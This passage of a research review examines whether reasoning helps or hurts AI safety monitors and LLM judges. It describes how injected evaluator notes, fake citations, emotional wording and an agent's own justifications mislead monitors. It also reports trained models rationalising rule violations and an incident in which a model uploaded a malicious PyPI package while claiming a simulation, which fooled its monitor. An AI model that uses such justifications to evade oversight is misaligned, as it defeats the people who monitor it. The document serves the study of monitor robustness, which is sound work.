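The left-hand side is the information R gives about Y to someone who already knows X. But the equation also holds for a model that solves hard maths problems by reasoning, so it can't show that traces are useless. As Na acknowledges, a trace can make an answer easier to compute without adding information. For example, the numbers in 4,817 × 2,903 determine the product, but most people need to write out the working to find it.

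Na measured how much the trace mattered in practice. Sampling several traces for each input and taking the majority verdict changed the outcome on 5.08% of inputs. Na assumes that the monitor forms an initial verdict and then writes a trace that agrees with it with probability 1 − ε. Under this assumption, reasoning can correct a wrong initial verdict at most ε of the time, and Na estimates ε as 5.08%.

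But resampling compares traces with one another, while ε concerns how often they agree with the first glance. Someone who multiplies the same two numbers on paper ten times will probably get the same product each time, even if they didn't know it beforehand. The 5.08% measures how much the verdict depends on which trace the model samples, and the effect of writing a trace at all could be larger.

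Resampling also keeps the input fixed. Suppose an agent claims that old records aren't customer data, and this claim settles the monitor's verdict before it writes any reasoning. Every resampled trace would then support approval, and the verdict would never change. The monitor would look stable even though the agent's claim had determined the verdict.

### Looking for the verdict before the trace

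Na's second test used a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from a model's internal activity. Na trained the probe on the monitor's state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. The probe's average confidence that a case was harmful was about 0.67 both early and late in the trace. Na infers from this that the monitor settles the verdict before it writes the trace.

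In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found that verdicts can change greatly during reasoning. They interrupted monitors after each token of the trace and asked for a verdict. In one example, a user made a harmless request for the script of a short video about making money with AI tools. The probability of "unsafe" began at 9% and fell to almost zero while the trace described the video as creative and possibly educational. It then climbed to 99%, the wrong verdict, as the trace turned to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, although nobody had argued that the request was harmful.

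On average, the probability of "unsafe" rose in the same way across the harmless cases that monitors wrongly flagged. Because Chegini and colleagues selected cases that ended in a wrong verdict, we can't tell from these averages how often traces change verdicts overall. In Na's average, rises in some cases can cancel out falls in others. Both findings could be right if most verdicts barely move and a minority move a great deal.

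Probes are also hard to interpret. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested what probes could decode just before a model mentioned an option that it would later reject. With Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the option about to be mentioned 97% of the time. A second probe at the same point identified the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next few words. In a different set-up with Qwen3-8B, however, the final answer was easier to decode than the option about to be mentioned. Still, a trace about a harmful request is likely to mention harm repeatedly, so Na's probe may partly have been detecting words that the monitor was about to write.

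Changing a model's internal state gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's final answer could be read from its internal state before the reasoning began, and that altering this signal made the model change its answer. Some of the reasoning traces then supported the new answer with invented facts, and others reached it by a step that didn't follow.

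The experiment most relevant to persuasion is in Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026). They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. They then trained probes to predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether the hint would make it switch its answer. Given one case where the model switched and one where it didn't, the probes ranked the two correctly 65% to 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This held even though the researchers had left out every case in which the trace mentioned the hint.

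A persuasive input can therefore influence the model before it writes any of its reasoning trace. A single-pass classifier built on the same model would be exposed to that influence too, so removing the trace wouldn't remove it. But the probes were far from perfect, so the trace may also have an effect of its own. The models kept their original answers most often on algebra problems and followed hints more readily on common-sense questions.

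### Why near-certain scores reduce recall

Reasoning can also change how confident a monitor is. Chegini and colleagues measured what this does to recall when an operator allows a false-positive rate of only 1%, as an operator might if each false alarm blocks a legitimate user. They ran each model with reasoning on and off. These are some of their results for safety monitoring, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
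|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on safety traces | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |

Reasoning made little difference to accuracy in most rows, but it lowered recall in all of them. It lowered Llama 3 8B's recall by only 2.3 points before the model was trained on safety traces and by 26.2 points afterwards, so the training made the loss much worse. The training can't be the only cause, because QwQ-32B lost nearly as much without it.

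With reasoning on and an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the trained Llama monitor caught 76.9% of harmful cases but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. Cutting false alarms to 1% of harmless cases means raising the threshold until about 14 of every 15 disappear. This loses little recall if the false alarms have lower scores than the genuine catches. Without reasoning, many of the monitor's mistakes scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so a higher threshold could remove them. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of its mistakes, so raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarms also removed genuine catches.

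If the false alarms and the genuine catches were completely mixed together near the top of the scale, removing 14 in 15 of the first would also remove 14 in 15 of the second. Recall would then be about:

76.9% × (1 / 15.3) = 5%

The measured figure was 13.8%, so the scores still separated the two groups to some extent, but not by much.

Pushing a monitor's scores towards 0 or 1 does damage only if harmless cases end up ranked above harmful ones. If the cases stay in the same order, the operator can move the threshold and get exactly the same recall. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't fix a wrong ranking, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out for models answering science questions. Only some of the reasoning models in that study had polarised scores. The researchers suspect that training a model to weigh several options keeps its scores more spread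 out, though they didn't test this.

Na found a similar gap at the same false-positive rate, with recall of 44.8% for the small single-pass classifier and 10.1% for a reasoning monitor. Those monitors differ in size and design, so Chegini and colleagues' results are better evidence that reasoning itself causes the gap.

Reasoning doesn't always reduce recall at strict thresholds. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could spot answers that a source document didn't support. On a set of questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers at the ordinary threshold, so the operator barely had to raise the threshold. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2%. Across all six such sets, averaging gave a recall of 58.0%, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and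 39.2% with it. An operator who can run a monitor both ways may therefore avoid most of the loss in recall.

### Cases that never reach a human reviewer

Polarised scores may also make persuasion harder to catch afterwards. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explains that a system can save money by letting models handle clear cases and sending uncertain ones to people, but only if the models' confidence matches their accuracy. The vendor's rules that Li and colleagues reproduced likewise send messages with middling scores to review.

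Suppose a single-pass classifier and a reasoning monitor would each give a harmful request a score of 0.90 and block it. Someone then adds an argument for approving the request. The classifier's score drops to 0.50, so the request goes to a human reviewer. If the reasoning monitor rejects the argument in its trace, its score might rise to 0.98, and the system blocks the request. If it accepts the argument, its score might fall to 0.02, and the request goes through without human review.

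These scores are invented, and the step from polarised confidence to missed reviews is an inference. None of these experiments on confidence tested harmful cases that came with an argument for approval. Chegini and colleagues tracked scores through the trace only for harmless cases that monitors wrongly flagged, so their results don't show whether scores similarly fall towards zero when a monitor is persuaded to approve a harmful case. If they do, flip rates will understate the danger, because they don't measure whether a reviewer would have seen the case.

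### When reasoning does improve verdicts

The strongest evidence that traces help comes from Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety dataset with and without traces written by DeepSeek-R1. These are some of the F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the standard safety tests | 83.2 | 84.1 |
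| OpenAI Moderation | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| XSTest | 87.9 | 93.8 |
| Aegis 2.0, answers only | 81.2 | 77.0 |
| DynaGuardrail, custom policies | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| CoSA, custom policies | 81.8 | 88.2 |

The average gain on the standard tests was under one point, close to Na's result. The gains were larger on some of the harder tests, such as CoSA, which requires a monitor to apply policies that can contradict its training, such as allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script. CoSA scores varied by about two points between repeated runs, so the gain of more than six points is probably real.

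Differences in task difficulty would explain much of this. In Na's experiments, a single number computed from the classifier's internal state ranked a harmful case above a harmless one about 93% of the time, which leaves little to work out step by step. Sreedhar and colleagues likewise found that their reasoning monitor judged 85% of its training cases correctly in all four attempts. Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps or combines several rules, or when the monitor must look something up.

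Results outside safety fit this explanation. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test that stopped small models after each step of a maths problem and asked for the answer. The models rarely got it right early on and gradually became more accurate, so they can't have settled on the answer before writing. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4% on DROP, a set of questions that require working something out from a passage. Even on these questions, reasoning slightly lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate, from 7.0% to 6.4%.

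More reasoning doesn't always help with a difficult task. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as judges on 929 messages, of which 159 were disguised attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. Turning on thinking mode lowered F1 in every model tried.

But even with thinking off, Le and colleagues required each judge to write down the sender's apparent intent, assess the potential harm and criticise its own draft verdict before giving a final one. These instructions did better than a set that asked for the verdict directly, although the two sets also gave different guidance. The experiment therefore compares a short, structured trace with the same trace plus extra thinking. The extra thinking was limited to 1,024 tokens for some models and to a "low" setting for others.

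Sreedhar and colleagues also found that brief reasoning often worked as well as long reasoning. On the standard tests, monitors that wrote a single sentence of about 15 tokens scored 84.1, the same as monitors that wrote about 300 tokens. On the custom policies, the monitors that wrote more scored higher, 87.8 compared with 85.4.

Model size does less than task difficulty to explain when reasoning helps. Sreedhar and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma-3-4B, half the size of their Llama model, and reasoning raised its average on the standard tests by 2.3 points, more than for Llama. Le and colleagues' commercial models are among the most capable in any of these studies, and extra thinking made them worse. Islam and colleagues used the same 8B model as Sreedhar and colleagues but found that simple traces made it worse. Training may explain the difference. Islam and colleagues had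 the model write its own training traces and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while Sreedhar and colleagues used filtered traces from a much larger model and retrained the whole network.

### Learning from traces without writing them

Training on reasoning traces can improve a monitor even if it never writes one afterwards. Sreedhar and colleagues trained another version of their Llama monitor with traces for half the examples and only verdicts for the rest, so that it could work with or without writing a trace. Writing one did not improve its score on the standard tests, which was 84.7 without a trace and 84.6 with one. Both scores beat the 83.2 of the model trained without traces.

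Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, began with a monitor that wrote its reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with six steps of internal computation. The finished 8B monitor averaged 84.23 on judging requests, compared with 84.40 for GuardReasoner at the same size, and the method made verdicts 12.9 times faster. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that in six of nine settings, a monitor with hidden reasoning beat the written-reasoning monitor used to train it.

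These monitors keep most of the benefit of reasoning without writing text in which they might restate someone else's argument. They still do extra computing before the verdict, so they don't show that a single pass is enough. Neither study tested whether leaving out the written text makes a monitor harder to persuade.

The way monitors learn to write traces may explain why they seldom overturn a first impression. Sreedhar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct label for each case and asked it to reason about why that label applied. According to Na, GuardReasoner's training traces also support verdicts that were already known. A model that learns from such examples mostly practices defending a verdict rather than correcting a mistaken first impression. General reasoning ability might help more against a bad argument, but QwQ-32B has it and still lost most of its recall at a strict threshold.

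On CoSA, which tests unfamiliar policies, the monitor that could work in either mode scored 86.5 with a written trace and 83.2 without one. The trace is therefore more likely to help or hinder a persuasive argument when a monitor has to interpret an unfamiliar rule than when it is sorting familiar kinds of harm.

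## Single-pass and reasoning judges tested side by side

How easily a judge is persuaded may depend less on whether it reasons than on which model it is and what it has to decide. If so, judges that don't reason should differ widely from one another, and a judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Replacing the model should also affect the verdicts more than turning on its reasoning. Three studies from October and November 2026 allow a partial check of these predictions because they gave single-pass models and language-model judges the same cases.

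### Fourteen single-pass models and a misleading note

Subramanian asked 14 typed decision models and several language-model judges to choose the better of two answers. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, its Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 both with and without reasoning. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning, was a further comparison. The language models had to output only a verdict and a probability, so those that reasoned did so before answering.

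In 300 pairs, Subramanian then added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer. Half the pairs came from JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, and half from LLMBar, which tests whether it notices that an answer ignored the instructions. Every judge had orders to disregard claims about grading inside the answers. These are some of the results:

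| Judge | Reasons first? | Accuracy on JudgeBench, no note | Flip rate with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | No (single-pass) | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| d1-ultra | No (single-pass) | 84.6% | 0.4% |
| pplx-decider | No (single-pass) | 81.1% | 4.7% |
| Jev | No (single-pass) | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Kev-4B | No (single-pass) | 66.6% | 32.2% |
| Mercury-Decide | No (single-pass) | 79.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No | 65.6% | 77.3% |
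| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | No | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 94.7% | 0.4% |

Flip rates among judges that don't reason ranged from 0% to 77.3%. Five of the 14 single-pass models had flip rates below 5%, statistically indistinguishable from those of the larger language-model judges. The other nine lost between 16.7% and 49.0% of their correct verdicts.

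Training seems to explain the spread in flip rates better than accuracy or size does. Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B descend from the same base model and neither reasoned in this test, but the note flipped more than twice as many of Qwen's verdicts as Kev's. High accuracy didn't protect Mercury-Decide, which was among the most accurate single-pass models and also the easiest to mislead. Greater size didn't protect the Kev models either, as their flip rate rose from 23% at 0.8 billion parameters to 36% at nine billion.

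Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present. It seems to have counted the note against the answer that contained it. A judge can therefore treat an attempt to influence it as a warning sign without writing any reasoning.

GPT-5.6 is the only model that was tested with the note both with and without reasoning. Its flip rates of 2.3% and 1.1% correspond to about six and three changed verdicts, so the difference could easily be chance. Reasoning also had little room to help, since the note rarely changed the model's verdicts even without it.

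The note didn't argue for either answer, so it is more like an injected instruction than an embedded justification. Developers train many models to ignore instructions in the material they read, but a model that has learned this may still accept a bad argument.

The same model's flip rate varied with the form of the question, so a single robustness score would hide important differences. Subramanian also had the single-pass models assess each answer separately against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. This lowered Jev's flip rate from 23.3% to 4.9% and Mercury-Decide's from 49.0% to 19.8%, but raised Span-02's from 20.2% to 23.0%. DReX-Max, which the note never fooled in the direct comparison, lost 21.7% of its correct verdicts to a different kind of injected text when it used the checklist.

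### The missing measurement at four billion parameters

Without thinking, Qwen3.5-4B had the highest flip rate in the study. Subramanian also ran it with thinking on, as a control for the size of Kev-4B. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench, about level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and from 67.3% to 84.7% on LLMBar. But the study doesn't report a flip rate for this run, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made the model easier or harder to mislead.

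The formula for the share caught under pressure shows how much worse the flip rate would have to get before thinking did harm overall. Without thinking, the model averaged about 66% accuracy on the two sets, and the note flipped 77.3% of its correct verdicts:

0.66 × (1 − 0.773) = 0.15

It would therefore judge only about 15% of such pairs correctly. With thinking, it averaged about 84%, so its flip rate would have to exceed 82% before it did any worse:

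0.84 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.15

Thinking would thus almost certainly leave this judge with more correct verdicts, even if it made the judge slightly easier to persuade.

The accuracy comparison is also flawed because the model saw each pair in both orders without thinking, and Subramanian averaged the two results, but it saw each pair in only one order with thinking. Single judgments without thinking were right 62.9% of the time on JudgeBench, so the like-for-like gain from thinking is about 21 points. The thinking version also reached its 4,000-token limit on 63% of the JudgeBench pairs and had to answer from unfinished reasoning. Those verdicts were nearly as accurate as the rest, at 82.8% compared with 86.0%. The thinking version's median judgment took 117 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

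### Fake citations and emotional wording

Subramanian's other tests used CALM, a public collection of answer pairs for measuring judges' biases. In some pairs, the worse answer gains an invented citation. In others, the better answer is the same in substance but sounds angry, fearful or sad. These are the percentages of verdicts that changed:

| What changed | Kev-4B | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Opus 5.5, reasoning |
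|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer cites a book | 24 | 31 | 33 | 29 | 31 |
| Worse answer cites a web page | 17 | 28 | 32 | 30 | 27 |
| Better answer sounds angry | 60 | 69 | 91 | 86 | 91 |
| Better answer sounds fearful | 86 | 82 | 82 | 78 | 71 |
| Better answer sounds sad | 93 | 79 | 79 | 69 | 58 |
| Worse answer sounds cheerful | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every language-model judge, including Opus 5.5 with thinking. They changed somewhat fewer of Kev-4B's verdicts, and 18% to 28% of those from the four other single-pass models that Subramanian tested this way. Emotional wording swayed both kinds of judge. The other nine single-pass models have no published results on citations or tone.

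With reasoning, GPT-5.6 changed its verdict less often in response to citations and to each unhappy tone, by two to ten percentage points. This is mild evidence that reasoning protects a judge. However, the reasoning version again saw each pair in only one order while the other version saw both, and nobody reran either version on unchanged pairs. Each test used only about 150 questions, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. Differences between models were larger, especially for sad wording, which changed 58% of one judge's verdicts and 93% of another's.

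It is also doubtful that the citations persuaded the judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that most citations in CALM's released data seem to belong to other questions, and a judge has good reason to mark down an answer that cites an irrelevant book. Even when the same study used new citations made to fit each answer, the single-pass models tended to rate the answer with the citation less favorably. Their typical accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. Subramanian counts verdict changes in either direction, so the 30% probably includes many cases in which the citation counted against the answer.

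Similarly, the large effects of tone come from making a good answer look bad, which in a safety monitor would be a false alarm. Someone who wants approval would try to make bad material look good. The closest test of that is the cheerful version of the worse answer, which changed only 1% or 2% of verdicts for most judges. An angry or fearful rewrite may also make an answer harder to follow, in which case judges are partly right to mark it down.

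CALM also tests whether judges change their verdict when they should, by adding faulty reasoning to the better answer. The single-pass models rejected the faulty answer 95% to 98% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so 89% of the time without reasoning and 90% with it, and Opus 5.5 did so 93% of the time. The judges evidently didn't need to write out their reasoning to notice these flaws. But they could compare the faulty answer with a sound answer to the same question, which a monitor reading an agent's argument can't do.

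### One base model, with and without an explanation

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested Qwen3.8-27B and two typed decision models built from it, Perplexity Decider and Clef, on the same prompts. The three models therefore don't differ in size or original training. Qwen3.8-27B wrote a short explanation before its verdict, while the other two returned only probabilities. When the researchers added a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, the excess flip rate over all verdicts was 6% for Qwen3.8-27B, 26% for Perplexity Decider and 27% for Clef.

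These figures are the strongest evidence in the three studies that writing something before giving a verdict protects a judge, and they count against the idea that only the model and the task matter. But the typed decision models also had further training, received the question in a different form and reported their verdicts differently. According to the study, its design can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the missing explanation.

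The gap in total changed verdicts is also smaller than the gap in excess rates, because Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9% of its verdicts on identical input, while the other two changed none. Including those changes, Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15 verdicts in 100, compared with 26 and 27 for the others.

The three models were much closer across the study's 12 tests, which also covered length, tone, order and supposed authorship. The average excess was 8.6% for Qwen3.8-27B, 11.2% for Perplexity Decider and 11.8% for Clef. Some older judges did worse than the newest models of either design. Swapping the two answers changed 21% and 37% of verdicts beyond chance for two OpenAI models from 2024, compared with at most 6% for the five language-model judges from 2026. All seven wrote an explanation before giving a verdict, so explaining first doesn't guarantee resistance.

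Judges of both designs tended to fail on the same prompts. In a statistical model of the flips, how easily a prompt swayed the eight single-pass models had a correlation of 0.95 with how easily it swayed the 2026 language-model judges. Among the single-pass models, the type of test explained 25% of the variation in how far their probabilities moved, and the choice of model explained 1.4%.

That last figure seems to conflict with Subramanian's, where the flip rate could be 0% or 49% depending on the model. The results probably differ because the two studies added different things to the material. Whether a model has learned to ignore notes addressed to the evaluator depends on its maker. A preference for a calm tone is more likely to come from the ordinary text and human ratings that nearly all these models learned from.

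### Four tasks under one policy

Li and colleagues compared judges on tasks much closer to a safety monitor's work. Jev and five language-model judges screened requests to a chatbot, looked for instructions hidden in the results of an agent's tools, chose an agent's next action, and sorted phishing emails from legitimate ones. Two purpose-built classifiers were also tested on the tasks that suited them. Each condition had 100 cases, and every judge received the same content, questions and thresholds. Jev received the questions in typed form, while the language models received them as written instructions and had to state probabilities in their answers.

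Before any attack, the six general judges performed as follows. The last two columns show how often a judge changed its verdict when the researchers sent the same case again. All figures are percentages:

| Judge | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Phishing caught | Changed on repeat, requests | Changed on repeat, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79 | 27 | 62 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
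| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 15 | 64 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 17 | 61 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88 | 12 | 79 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81 | 9 | 77 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89 | 12 | 81 | 8.6 | 1.5 |

Jev's false-positive rate of 27% applies only to requests. On emails and hidden instructions, it flagged no harmless items, and the language-model judges flagged at most 1% of them. All six judges caught between 95% and 98% of the hidden instructions. Some of the language-model judges' rates of change on emails fall below the researchers' overall range of 4.0% to 8.6%.

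Which design best resisted attack depended on the task. Jev was at least as hard to mislead as the language models when screening requests, but under the strongest attack on phishing detection, Jev and the two GPT judges were misled more often than the GLM judges. These three also did worse than the GLM judges at detecting phishing without an attack. Because the weaker group includes both a single-pass model and two language models, the phishing results fit a difference between particular models better than a difference between designs.

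Li and colleagues ran the language-model judges in their default settings and don't report whether reasoning was on, so it is unclear whether the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Their median times ranged from 4 to 24 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for Jev. GPT-5.6 took 2.7 seconds with reasoning on in Subramanian's study, so the judges here had time for hidden reasoning. But all five models ran through a commercial relay service, which could also explain some of the delay. The results therefore compare a single-pass model with language models in general use, and can't show what reasoning contributed.

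Strictness may explain part of Jev's resistance on requests. A judge that rates anything suspicious as very harmful starts further above the threshold, so an attacker has to lower its score by more. Li and colleagues also see Jev's false alarms as linked to its robustness. A fairer comparison would set every judge to the same false-positive rate, as Na did, before attacking them.

### Rules and overall judgments

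Li and colleagues classify request screening as rule-based, because the answer depends on whether a message matches a listed hazard. Phishing detection is judgment-based, because no single sign is conclusive, so the judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together.

A small calculation shows why the second kind may give persuasion more room. Suppose that a judge rates how suspicious each of the four features of an email is, from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average:

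S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

The judge flags the email if S is at least 0.5. In an invented example, the sender scores 0.9, the links 0.7, and the urgency and tone 0.3 each. With equal weights, S is 0.55, and the judge flags the email. If something persuades the judge to count urgency and tone twice as heavily as the sender and the links, S falls to 0.47, and the email gets through. The email hasn't changed, and neither set of weights is obviously wrong.

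A rule such as "flag any email that asks for a password" has no weights to adjust. Someone could still misrepresent what the email asks for or dispute what counts as a password, but a judge can check both claims against the text. Reasoning can help with that check, but it helps less with the weighted average, because a judge can write a plausible defence of either set of weights.

One of Subramanian's experiments tests this idea by keeping the judge the same and changing the question. Jev's accuracy was 12.9 points lower when the worse answer was the more elaborate one than when the better answer was. When Subramanian gave Jev a reference answer and asked only whether each answer's conclusion agreed with it, the gap shrank to 0.1 points. For Kev-4B, a gap of 26.0 points disappeared. Part of that improvement came from assessing each answer separately, which by itself roughly halved Kev-4B's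 gap. Still, elaborate writing that had swayed a single-pass model had almost no effect once the model had something definite to check.

GPT-5.6 wrote the reference answers with reasoning on, so a reasoning model had already done the difficult part. Comparing answers to a reference also requires a question with one correct answer. On tasks with precise instructions and many acceptable answers, Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. A safety policy seldom supplies a reference answer for the case being judged.

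Wang and colleagues found that comments that added no facts flipped about a third of Jev's correct decisions, including about two-thirds of those that required judging a long story as a whole. Their explanation is that a question rarely settles how its standard applies to every case, so a comment can favour one reading without saying anything false. They tested only single-pass models, so their results don't show whether a reasoning judge would have noticed the change of reading.

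Uncertainty could also explain this pattern. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, most kinds of misleading text flipped 30% of the verdicts that single-pass models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Judgment-based verdicts tend to be less certain, so they may flip more often because more of them start near the threshold. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need rule-based and judgment-based cases on which a judge was equally confident. Li and colleagues' contrast also rests on one judgment-based task and one collection of English emails, and phishing differs from harmful requests in many other ways.

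Subramanian had judges read 292 records of AI agents working on websites and compared their verdicts with experts' labels. Deciding whether an agent had repeated actions unnecessarily is fairly mechanical, and GPT-5.6 scored an F1 of 87.5 without reasoning and 88.6 with it. Deciding whether an agent had caused unintended side effects requires a judgment about what it should have left alone. No judge scored above 36 on that question, with or without reasoning, and GPT-5.6 scored 29.3 without reasoning and 26.7 with it. Only 19 records contained side effects, which makes these scores imprecise and a high F1 harder to reach. The records included some of the agents' reasoning, but none of it was meant to persuade the judge.

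## What happens when a judge reads the justification of the party it is judging

Subramanian's judges read some of the web agents' reasoning along with their actions, as monitors of AI agents often do. That reasoning usually explains why the agent's next step is right, so the monitor reads the agent's justification even if nobody set out to persuade it. A monitor can be given the agent's reasoning whether or not the monitor writes out reasoning of its own.

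### How access can help or hurt

An action can look innocent to anyone who doesn't know its purpose. An agent might ask a user for full control of a computer to repair it or to misuse it, and the request would look the same. A model's written reasoning often makes its intentions explicit, so a monitor that reads it can tell the two apart. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this works only if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the written reasoning includes the incriminating part in a form that a monitor can read.

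*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse when they saw what small models did but not their reasoning. In several examples, a model's reasoning spelled out how its answer was connected to a planted hint, but the final answer didn't mention the connection. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI believes a monitor reading its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if the monitor had been running.

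This advantage may be shrinking. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less useful to monitors than earlier models' reasoning, and Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even on tasks where the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. Earlier experiments with such tasks had found perfect or nearly perfect monitoring.

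Reading the agent's justification can also do harm, because the monitor may judge the justification instead of the action. A monitor that sees only the command to delete old customer records has to decide whether the deletion breaks a rule. If it also reads the agent's argument for deleting them, it may instead decide whether the argument sounds reasonable.

Both effects fit into one formula. Let r be the monitor's recall from actions alone, h the share of missed cases that the agent's reasoning exposes, and f the share of caught cases that the reasoning explains away:

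change in recall = (1 − r) × h − r × f

Suppose that h is 40% and f is 10% (invented figures). If the monitor catches half of all harmful cases from actions alone, reading the reasoning raises its recall by 15 percentage points. If it already catches 90%, reading the reasoning lowers its recall by five points. Access to the reasoning therefore becomes less useful, and eventually harmful, as the actions alone reveal more.

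### Training that conflicts with a written rule

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for cases in which reading a model's reasoning leads a monitor to abandon a correct verdict. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with reinforcement learning in five settings. One setting rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and each of the other four rewarded it for recommending one kind of option: the safer, the riskier, the one with the immediate payoff or the one with the delayed payoff. They then gave each trained model written rules that required the opposite and tested it on about 60 new cases.

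As training went on, the models broke the rules more often and increasingly made excuses for it in their reasoning. In one trace, a model justified writing a racist essay on the grounds that it would make people angry and so help combat racism. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in which a model starts with a fixed conclusion, stresses the points in its favour and plays down the rest. Such a trace can accurately record how the model reached its answer, so a monitor that checks only for concealment will find nothing wrong.

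The set-up somewhat encouraged excuses. In the four settings with two options, the prompt asked the model which answer it believed was correct before it went through the rules. A stricter prompt reduced violations, but they still became more common with training in most settings.

The monitor was an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B. It read the rules, the reasoning and the answer, and decided whether the answer followed the spirit of the rules. Howe and Carroll then repeated the test without the reasoning and counted the violations that the monitor flagged in this second test but had approved in the first. The count rose during training in all five settings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, a more capable Google model that reasoned before its verdict, the count stayed between zero and two out of about 60.

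The rising count doesn't prove that the excuses became more convincing, because the models also broke the rules more often, which gave the small monitor more violations to get wrong. Howe and Carroll also don't count cases in which the reasoning exposed a violation the monitor would otherwise have missed, so the net effect of letting a monitor read the reasoning is unknown. They ran each experiment once and report no margins of error. Still, in every case they counted, a monitor that judged correctly without the reasoning reached the wrong verdict after reading it.

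Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also good at recognising the excuses as excuses. Howe and Carroll explained motivated reasoning to it and asked it to score traces from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). On 50 traces that one of them also scored, it gave the same score 27 times and came within one point 46 times. They disagreed with a large proportion of Llama 3 8B's verdicts when they tried it in the same role. Gemini sometimes failed too. In one case, the rules required the model being judged to choose the greatest long-term benefit. It chose the immediate payoff, arguing that it might not need the larger one in a year, and Gemini accepted this justification.

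Howe and Carroll point out that a small monitor misled by a justification won't mark the case as doubtful, so passing doubtful cases to a larger monitor wouldn't solve the problem.

### A capable monitor that believed in a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation.

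Anthropic then ran a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 over the records. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it believed the claim of a simulation and concluded that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the formula's terms, the reasoning explained away nearly everything the monitor would otherwise have flagged.

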